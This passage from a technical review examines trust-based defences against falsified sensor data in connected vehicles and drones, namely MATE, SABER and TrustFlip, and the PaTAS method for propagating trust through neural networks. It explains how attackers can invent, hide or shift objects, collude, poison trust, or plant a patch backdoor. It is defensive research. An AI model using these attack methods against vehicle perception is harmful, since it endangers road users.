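The agents themselves supply these estimates, and Hallyburton and Pajic list a falsified field of view among MATE's limitations. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian can have a hacked car report that something blocked its view. The aggregator could check this against its map and the positions of other vehicles, but a false report about a crowded street may be hard to disprove.

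### From trust to position

The aggregator uses trust in an agent to decide how far its reports can move the merged estimate. MATE multiplies the Kalman filter's fraction $K$, called the gain, by the agent's mean trust $\bar\tau$, so that a measurement $z$ changes the estimate $x$ to

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \bar\tau\,K\,(z - x)$$

In the earlier example of a pedestrian's distance, a trust of 0.25 would reduce the gain from 0.8 to 0.2, which has the same effect as treating the sensor as much noisier.

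Scaling a report's influence by trust slows the effect of a false report but does not prevent it. If no other agent can see the pedestrian and the gain stays at 0.2, ten false reports move the estimate 89% of the way to the false position, which takes one second at ten reports a second. For objects that probably do not exist, MATE's aggregator can also flag or remove those with low trust. Removal is risky when only one agent has noticed a real child, and an object with a trust of 0.25 may still justify slowing down.

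### What the simulations measured

Hallyburton and Pajic ran MATE in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scene, a self-driving car crosses a busy intersection with help from three roadside sensors. They measured tracking error with the OSPA score, which combines position errors with a penalty for reporting too many or too few objects.

In the preprint's main result, MATE removed 94% of the tracking error caused by the attack. If the error were 2 without an attack and 12 with one, MATE would reduce it to 2.6. That was in the easiest case, where one of four agents reported false objects that stayed in one place. When two of the four agents were attacked, MATE removed 76%. Another case study covered missing objects. None covered shifted objects, although the threat model includes them. Hallyburton's dissertation, *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy* (2025), claims that the method significantly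 reduced the impact of shifted objects in simulation.

The preprint also reports that MATE detects compromised agents with "near 90% accuracy", but this score measures how close each trust estimate is to the ideal value, not the share of compromised agents detected. The ideal value is 1 for an honest agent or a real object and 0 for a compromised agent or a false object, so an attacker with a mean trust of 0.13 scores 87%. The averages were 87% for agents and 92% for objects. A network with three honest agents at 0.99 and an attacker at 0.49 would also average 87%, although its estimate for the attacker would be almost useless. The abstract of the published conference version omits both the 94% and the 90% figures and claims only accurate detection and a significant reduction in error.

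Hallyburton and Pajic report that performance stays high without an attack, but a short calculation shows that the heavier weight on negative evidence still lowers trust in honest agents. If 10% of an honest agent's reports contradict the others because of ordinary errors, its mean trust settles near 0.90 with equal weights and near 0.75 when negative evidence counts three times. At 20% errors, these values fall to 0.80 and 0.57. A higher weight exposes attackers sooner but makes them harder to distinguish from cars with poor sensors.

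### One lie among many true reports

An attacker who lies about only one object can earn more trust than the honest car with 10% errors. If he tracks 20 objects, describes 19 truthfully and invents one, his mean trust settles near 0.95, or 0.86 if false reports count triple. Observing him for longer does not help, because his true and false reports accumulate in the same proportion.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABER to correct this. SABER keeps MATE's calculation as a first tier and adds a second tier that maintains a separate trust estimate for each suspicious agent-object pair.

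The system uses a running total to decide which pairs are suspicious. The total rises when the agent omits an object it should see or reports one that nobody else confirms. It falls, but never below zero, when the agent agrees with the others. If such disagreements normally occur in 5% of frames and the system looks for a rate of 50%, each disagreement adds $\ln(0.5/0.05)$, or 2.3, and each agreement subtracts 0.64. Three disagreements in a row bring the total to 6.9, while agreements soon cancel an isolated error. Most honest errors in Liu and colleagues' data were brief and more than 50 metres from the observing car, so SABER looks for persistent disagreements about nearby objects.

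For each suspicious pair, SABER calculates how strongly the other agents believe in the object, a number $q$ between 0 and 1. The consistency $v$ and the weight $w$ of the agent's report are then

$$v = d\,q + (1-d)(1-q), \qquad w = \lambda\,|2q-1|$$

where $d$ is 1 if the agent reported the object and 0 if it did not, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. The weight is zero when the others are undecided. The agent's own reports never enter $q$, whereas in MATE's sums an agent's report of a false object also raises the trust in the object by which MATE then judges the agent.

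SABER caps an agent's final trust at its lowest score for any pair being assessed. The attacker with 19 true reports and one false one would have a separate estimate for the false object. If that estimate starts at Beta(1.9, 0.1) and receives ten full units of negative evidence, its mean falls to 0.16. SABER would then cap the attacker's trust at 0.16, and his true reports could not raise it.

The team compared the two systems on OPV2V, a simulated dataset of vehicles that share perception data. SABER's AUC for identifying attackers was up to 0.427 higher than MATE's when vehicles shared lists of objects, and up to 0.337 higher when they shared intermediate features of their neural networks. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, MATE's was at most 0.573 where the gap was largest, which is little better than guessing. The comparison favours SABER because its designers chose persistent attacks on one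 or a few objects, the kind it was built to detect. MATE's weakness against these attacks still matters, since an attacker who wants to cause a collision has no reason to lie about more than one car. SABER is also limited, because its threat model has only one attacker and excludes agents that falsely claim an object is out of view.

### When honest vehicles disagree

All these systems treat disagreement as a sign that someone's data is bad. The SABER team had earlier shown how an attacker can exploit this without sending any false data, in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their attack, TrustFlip, uses a physical object that vehicles detect from some directions but not from others. When one honest car misses the object and its neighbours report it, the defence treats the honest car as unreliable and reduces its influence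 or excludes it. The network then loses whatever only that car could see.

The team tested TrustFlip against four defences, including MATE. In the worst combination, the defence flagged or suppressed the targeted honest car in 87.76% of scenarios. The attack reduced average precision, a measure of detection quality, by up to 6 percentage points. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the detector and the defence to design the object, but not to use it on the road.

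Origin checks can't help here, because every report is genuine and every signature is valid. Adjusting the sensitivity does not solve the problem either. A defence sensitive enough to detect subtle lies also detects subtle honest disagreements, and a rule that lets one persistent disagreement lower a car's trust, as SABER's does, could make the attack easier. The researchers propose a partial remedy, TrustReflect, in which each car marks the regions where its own perception looks doubtful and the network ignores those regions when it calculates trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35 to 100%. However, a car sending false data could avoid losing trust by marking the region it is lying about as doubtful.

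### Colluding majorities and trusted agents that turn

MATE can only compare agents with each other because it has no access to the truth. Suppose five agents all start at Beta(1,1), and three of them agree to report the same false car. Their reports add 1.5 to $\alpha$ and the silence of the two honest agents adds 1 to $\beta$, so mean trust in the false car is 0.56. If each agent then receives one full unit of evidence based on that value, trust in the liars rises to 0.52 and trust in the honest agents falls to 0.48. Without other evidence, the gap widens in the next round. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge coordinated attackers as a limitation. Attackers who each invent a different object are easier to handle because they contradict one another, so whether compromised agents agree matters more than how many there are.

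Prior knowledge can protect an honest minority. If the two honest agents are well-protected roadside sensors with a trust of 0.9 and the three liars are unknown cars with a trust of 0.3, then $\alpha$ rises to 1.9 and $\beta$ to 2.8, and trust in the false car is only 0.40. An operator might use evidence about origin to set the starting trust, giving more to agents with protected sensors and recent security updates, and then adjust it based on their behaviour.

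A strong prior also keeps trust high in an agent that starts sending false data. Under the drift rule above, with $\rho$ at 0.05, an agent that sends false data in every frame adds at most 20 to $\beta$. If it started at Beta(9,1), its mean trust falls to 0.30. If it started at Beta(90,10), which has the same mean of 0.9, its mean trust never falls below 0.75, however long the false data continues, because the drift keeps restoring the prior. Tripling the weight of negative evidence lowers this limit only to 0.56. An operator who trusts roadside sensors should therefore give them a prior with a high mean but little weight.

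MATE also treats the trust of each agent and each object as statistically independent, which keeps the calculation fast, but real failures are often linked. If someone finds a flaw in one manufacturer's software, every car from that manufacturer becomes less reliable at once, yet MATE still has to estimate the drop in trust separately for each car. Honest agents can also make the same mistake. In the worked example, the two silent agents might be cars with the same detector, which fails to recognise an unusual vehicle. MATE would then count their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence, although it is worth little more than one.

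### Drones without a central computer

MATE relies on an uncompromised aggregator, because an attacker who controlled it could ignore the trust scores. *PG* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2024) protects the computation by combining cryptography with methods from fault-tolerant computing, so that sensor fusion still works when some of the servers are malicious. Jin and colleagues ran their system with 261 sensors in the cloud and with 19 small devices. Protecting the servers does not reveal which sensors are sending false data, so such a system would still need something like MATE.

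Another response is to do without the aggregator. In *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025), each drone in a surveillance network makes its own estimate of how trustworthy its neighbours' reports are. The drones' cameras point straight down, so little blocks their view and the field of view is easy to calculate. The drones exchange positions and tracked objects, not images, which takes less than 35 kilobits a second per drone, compared with about 500 megabits a second for uncompressed video.

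Each drone weights each neighbour's report by that neighbour's share of the total trust. Suppose three neighbours report positions of 100, 100 and 103 metres with equal precision. The plain average is 101 metres. If the first two each have a trust of 0.9 and the third has 0.2, the weighted average is 100.3 metres.

Hallyburton and Pajic simulated 25 drones, some of which began reporting false objects after 1.5 seconds. Precision, the share of reported objects that were real, dropped at first even with trust estimation, then returned to its earlier level once the drones had identified the attackers. Without trust estimation, it stayed low. The trust estimates were about 80% accurate on the same kind of closeness score as MATE's. Accuracy improved as the number of drones rose from 10 to 50, and declined as more drones were compromised.

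These results depend on drones having overlapping views. In one layout of ten drones, one drone's view overlapped with no other, so no other drone could check its reports, while another shared parts of its view with four neighbours. If a compromised drone invents an object where only it can see, MATE's formulas may raise trust in the object, because the only report supports it. A single report from a drone with a trust of 0.9 raises trust in the object from 0.5 to 0.66. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that a wrong prior does the most harm in such sparse networks, where few observations can correct it.

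A drone also has to decide whether to trust its own data. Many older methods for detecting false reports assume that the machine running them is trustworthy. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) drops this assumption for cars. Its method tests sampled groups of vehicles against a reference from earlier frames and counts how often each vehicle passes. It labels a vehicle malicious only if it never passes, so it might miss a car that misreports one object for a few seconds, since that car could pass some tests.

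Where no other vehicle is observing an area, better coverage would help more than a better formula. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest using trust estimates to plan flights, sending a highly trusted drone to observe objects and agents that the network can't assess confidently.

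## Carrying trust through a neural network

MATE keeps a trust estimate for each vehicle and each object, but a single vehicle's neural network may also combine data of uneven quality. It might receive camera images over a protected link and LiDAR points over an open one, or an attacker might have mislabelled some of its training images. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Parallel Trust Assessment System that tracks these differences through the network. The system runs alongside an ordinary classifier and attaches a trust estimate to each prediction. It doesn't change the predictions, so it cannot make the classifier less accurate.

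### Bad evidence and missing evidence

PaTAS uses subjective logic, an extension of probabilistic logic that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An opinion about a claim consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, where

$$b + d + u = 1, \qquad P = b + a\,u$$

The base rate $a$ is the probability one would give the claim without any evidence. PaTAS sets it to 0.5. The projected probability $P$ is the opinion converted into an ordinary probability. In PaTAS, the claim is always that something, such as a pixel, a weight or a prediction, rests on reliable evidence.

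With $r$ pieces of evidence for the claim and $s$ against it, the opinion is

$$(b, d, u) = \frac{(r,\ s,\ W)}{r + s + W}$$

where $W$, set to 2, ensures that some uncertainty always remains. Suppose a car has checked the data from a camera link several times:

| Checks passed and failed | Opinion $(b, d, u)$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 passed, 0 failed | (0.8, 0, 0.2) | 0.9 |
| None yet | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
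| 49 passed, 49 failed | (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | 0.5 |
| 0 passed, 8 failed | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.1 |

A probability of 0.5 would describe both a link nobody has checked and one that fails half the time. MATE's notation distinguishes them as Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50), respectively.

### Discounting and fusion

Discounting weakens an opinion that arrives through a partly reliable intermediary. If $P$ is the projected probability for the intermediary and $(b', d', u')$ is the opinion it passes on, the result is

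$$(P b',\ P d',\ 1 - P(b' + d'))$$

PaTAS then combines opinions from several sources using averaging fusion, which converts each opinion back into evidence and takes the mean. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) describes this method.

In a neural network, each weight acts as the intermediary for one input. Take a neuron with two inputs whose weights both have the opinion (0.6, 0, 0.4), so that $P$ is 0.8. The opinion on one input is (0.9, 0, 0.1), which discounting reduces to (0.72, 0, 0.28). The result then depends on the other input:

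| Second input | Opinion on the neuron's output | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Good: (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.72, 0, 0.28) | 0.86 |
| Unknown: (0, 0, 1) | (0.56, 0, 0.44) | 0.78 |
| Known to be bad: (0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.36, 0.36, 0.28) | 0.50 |

An unknown input makes the output more uncertain, while a bad one also creates disbelief.

The alternative, cumulative fusion, adds up the evidence instead of averaging it. Two good inputs would give a belief of 0.84, and 784 good inputs, one for each pixel in an image of a handwritten digit, would leave an uncertainty of 0.0005. Ouattara and colleagues chose averaging because adding would leave almost no uncertainty in any wide layer. According to *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007), averaging suits cases such as two observers assessing the same evidence. Each pixel is separate evidence, so the choice of averaging is a practical one.

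### Trust in learned weights

During training, each weight changes in proportion to its gradient. PaTAS treats a small gradient as a sign that a weight has settled, and a large one as a sign that the data keeps correcting it. After each batch of training examples, it updates the weights' opinions in three steps:

1. For each neuron, it counts incoming weights with gradients below a threshold $\epsilon$ as favourable evidence and the others as unfavourable. If 27 of 30 gradients are small, the opinion is (0.84, 0.09, 0.06). PaTAS then adjusts this for trust in the batch's labels, since a correction from a doubtful label reveals little about the weight.
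2. It fuses the result with the existing opinion on each of the neuron's incoming weights.
3. It multiplies each weight's opinion by a cautious combination of the opinions on its input and on the labels, using the lower belief and the higher disbelief of the two.

Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge that gradient size is only a proxy for reliability. The gradient of a weight is the neuron's error multiplied by the input, so an input that is always zero gives a zero gradient, which counts as favourable evidence even though the weight has learned nothing.

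A network that has learned something false may also have small gradients. When the researchers replaced all the labels in a medical dataset, the network matched 96 to 98% of the false training labels but got only 3 to 4% of the test cases right. PaTAS assigned it zero trust, but the researchers had specified that the labels were bad. Without that information, the weights would probably have looked stable.

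The choice of threshold raises a similar doubt. For a network trained on trusted images of digits, final trust was 0.989 at every threshold tested from 0.05 to 1. Hardly any gradients can therefore have exceeded even 0.05, so almost all the evidence was favourable. Trust fell to 0.573 only when the threshold was 0.001.

### From one layer to a final score

To assess a prediction, PaTAS starts with opinions on the inputs. At each neuron it discounts every input's opinion by the opinion on the corresponding weight, then fuses the results:

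$$T_{\text{out}} = \bigoplus_i \big(T_{\theta_i} \otimes T_{x_i}\big)$$

Here $T_{x_i}$ is the opinion on input $i$, $T_{\theta_i}$ is the opinion on its weight, $\otimes$ is discounting and $\oplus$ is fusion. PaTAS repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has computed an opinion on each class.

For a single image, the trust calculation can include only the neurons that the image activates. Ouattara and colleagues call this an inference-path trust assessment. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, each filter's output is weighted by the share of positions where the filter was active.

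A distrusted weight increases uncertainty but never creates disbelief, because discounting only shrinks the belief and disbelief already in the input's opinion. Trust also tends to shrink with depth. If every weight has a $P$ of 0.9, belief in a fully trusted image falls to 0.73 after three layers, 0.48 after seven and 0.005 after fifty. Raw trust values from shallow and deep networks are therefore not comparable, and Ouattara and colleagues rescale them for one of their tests.

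In the comparison with other detectors, PaTAS combines trust with the classifier's own confidence, $\hat{p}$, in a single score:

$$\text{score} = P\,\hat{p} + \frac{1-P}{K}, \qquad P = P_{\text{model}} \times P_{\text{input}}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign is 98% confident, the trust in its path is 0.625 and the trust in its input is 0.8. Then $P$ is 0.5, and the score is $0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5/43$, or about 0.50. With no trust at all, the score would be 1/43, as if the classifier were guessing.

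The formula resembles the weighted average used earlier for a possibly falsified pedestrian. But Ouattara and colleagues say that trust in PaTAS is not a probability of correctness, so a prediction with a score of 0.50 is not necessarily right half the time. They therefore fit a separate calibration step on clean images. Using $1/K$ also assumes that all 43 signs are equally common, which is untrue on most roads.

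### Experiments with supplied opinions

In three of the four experiments, the researchers themselves chose the opinions on the training data, so these experiments test whether trust moves through a network sensibly, but not whether PaTAS can find bad data.

The first experiment used 569 medical samples, each with 30 measurements, to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant. The researchers added noise to features or labels and marked them as uncertain. The table gives the final trust for a fully trusted input, with a threshold of 0.1.

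| Opinion on features | Opinion on labels | Trust | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Trusted | 0.88 | 97% |
| Uncertain | Trusted | 0.32 | 96% |
| Trusted | Uncertain | 0.29 | 94% |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0.28 | 85% |
| Mixed: (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | Mixed: (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.11 | 85% |

The last two rows describe the same degraded data and differ only in the opinions, yet trust falls from 0.28 to 0.11. The final trust therefore depends heavily on what the operator believes about the data, and a wrong belief would distort it.

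On noisy images of MNIST digits, with opinions set to fully uncertain, increasing the hidden layer from 16 to 128 neurons raised test accuracy from 72% to 93% but raised trust only from 0.306 to 0.337. The smallest network reached a trust of 0.778 when the researchers trained it on trusted data.

The third experiment simulated a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. The researchers swapped the labels of some 6s and 9s and added a small patch to the top-left corner of those images, altering one third of the training set. They set PaTAS to distrust the patch pixels and the swapped labels. With a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, trust in the output was 0.90 for the unpoisoned digit 3 and 0.58 for 6. The network labelled 97% of clean 6s correctly but only 1% of 6s with the patch, so an ordinary accuracy test on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor.

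This result is useful because PaTAS linked the bad training data to the right output. But the gap was almost the same with a one-pixel patch, which suggests that the distrusted labels caused most of it.

PaTAS was much worse at distinguishing patched images from clean ones when both entered as fully trusted. In the revised paper, clean and patched 6s both had a path trust of 0.503. An earlier version reported a small fall, from 0.482 for clean 6s to 0.449 for patched ones. Marking the patch pixels as distrusted added only 0.011 of disbelief.

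That number is small partly because the trust calculation does not use the size of the weights, so each pixel has a similar influence on trust however much the classifier relies on it. The patch largely determined the network's answer, but it covers only 16 of 784 pixels, or 2%, and 2% of 0.503 is about 0.010.

### Experiments with estimated opinions

In the fourth experiment, PaTAS had to estimate trust in each input from the image itself. It compares every pixel with that pixel's usual value in the training images. If the pixel is $z$ standard deviations from its mean, its conformity is

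$$g = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\max(z-1,\,0)^2\right)$$

so a pixel one deviation away has a conformity of 1, at two deviations the value is 0.61, and at three it is 0.14. Pixels that vary little in training get more weight, up to a cap of 64, because an unusual value there is stronger evidence that something is wrong.

PaTAS then adds up the evidence from all the pixels, counting 50 units for a pixel of weight one. For a traffic sign image of 1,024 pixels, the total is more than 25,000 units, which leaves an uncertainty below 0.0001. The estimated trust is then almost a weighted average of the conformities, and it no longer distinguishes bad from unknown. Adding the evidence also treats neighbouring pixels as independent, although they usually change together.

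The method works well when every image has the same layout. MNIST digits are centred on a black background, so white pixels in a corner are unusual and a patch there is easy to detect. Ouattara and colleagues report that PaTAS detects patched images without being given the trigger. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated relied on the same black borders.

Traffic signs appear in different light and from different angles, so no single pixel is a reliable guide. The largest weight for any pixel was 52.3 on MNIST but only 1.8 on the signs. Accordingly, a PaTAS network detected random corruption with an AUC of 0.972 for digits, 0.835 for clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, and 0.545 for traffic signs, which is close to guessing. An engineer can calculate these weights before training to find out whether the method is likely to fail, which few of the detectors in earlier sections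 allow.

The researchers also tested small convolutional networks, including one for CIFAR-10. The table compares the AUCs of the full PaTAS score, the estimated trust in the input alone, and ordinary softmax confidence. The detector had to find corrupted images in the first three rows and images of an unfamiliar kind in the last two.

| Test | Full PaTAS score | Input trust alone | Softmax confidence |
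|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted digits | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.662 |
| Corrupted clothing images | 0.859 | 0.994 | 0.711 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.700 |
| Clothing images shown to a digit network | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| Digits shown to a clothing network | 0.201 | 0.481 | 0.281 |

In four of the five tests, the input estimate did better alone than after PaTAS combined it with path trust and the classifier's confidence. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge that the input opinions, not propagation, account for the detection of unusual and corrupted images. The AUC of 0.201 means that the clothing network usually gave unfamiliar digits higher scores than real clothing. Digits activate few of the network's filters, and PaTAS rated these short paths as more trustworthy. The researchers warn against using the score for this purpose.

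The paper also compares PaTAS with Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and energy, but only on the fully connected networks. On the convolutional networks, stronger image features might have made these three detectors harder to beat.

The corruption in these tests was random, but an attacker could choose changes that keep each pixel within its normal range. Such changes do not reduce conformity while the deviation stays below one. Adaptive attacks of this kind defeated most of the detectors that examine only the image. Ouattara and colleagues do not claim a bound on how far even a limited poisoning attack could shift the trust values. Their convergence proof assumes an idealised network with stable gradients and covers only the fusion step of the weight update, so it does not guarantee protection against an attacker.

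### What propagation adds

PaTAS can provide some evidence that a classifier learned from bad data, something a detector that examines only the input cannot do. On CIFAR-10, average path trust was 0.697 for a network trained on clean labels and 0.521 for one trained on noisy labels.

In another test, the researchers switched a growing share of training labels. Trust dropped as soon as any labels were wrong, and measuring it required no test data. Softmax confidence was a better guide to how many labels were wrong, but it required a clean test set. PaTAS is therefore more useful here for detecting that labels are wrong than for estimating how many.

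PaTAS is very sensitive to distrusted labels because it assigns full trust to a batch only if every label in it is fully trusted. If 1% of labels are distrusted at random, about 72% of batches of 128 contain at least one distrusted label. This sensitivity is valuable if the opinions on labels come from an independent check. If the operator already knows which labels are wrong, removing them is simpler.

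Path trust improved the detection of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs only slightly, if at all, with the full score reaching 0.732 and the input estimate 0.723. On a mixture of clean and corrupted photographs, the full score was also no better than softmax confidence at separating right from wrong answers (AUC 0.798 versus 0.807). The strongest argument for propagating trust is therefore its use in auditing how a model was trained, rather than in screening individual images.

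### Opinions based on the source

PaTAS does not verify where data came from. Its opinions on inputs and labels can come from an outside assessment or from statistics like those above, or they can be set to fully uncertain when nothing is known. If the opinion on an image is fully uncertain, the opinion on the prediction is too, however reliable the weights are.

Pixel statistics cannot replace evidence about the source, because replayed footage of a real pedestrian may match the training images perfectly. A valid tag from a protected camera could provide this evidence, as could an assessment of the components that handle the data. *WIP* (2024), a conference presentation, proposes using a risk assessment to derive subjective-logic opinions on a vehicle's electronic control units. In a workshop paper, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) convert several human annotators' votes on training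 labels into opinions. Annotators can agree on a wrong label, so this method measures consensus more directly than whether the labels are correct.

When a whole frame comes from one source, passing the opinion assigned to that source through every layer adds little. Every pixel starts with the same opinion, and discounting and averaging preserve the ratio of belief to disbelief. If the link is assigned belief 0.6, disbelief 0.2 and uncertainty 0.2, belief in the prediction is still three times disbelief, and only uncertainty has grown. An engineer could instead apply the opinion directly to the classifier's output, which would take less computing.

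Propagating trust is more useful when a network combines inputs from different sources, such as a signed camera image and unsigned LiDAR data. But the trust calculation would need to reflect how much the network uses each source. In the timing attacks on sensor fusion, for example, one detector seemed to rely mainly on LiDAR. If half of such a network's inputs came from a trusted camera, PaTAS could give the prediction substantial trust even though it depended almost entirely on the untrusted LiDAR. Ouattara and colleagues leave a version that accounts for the size of the weights to future work.
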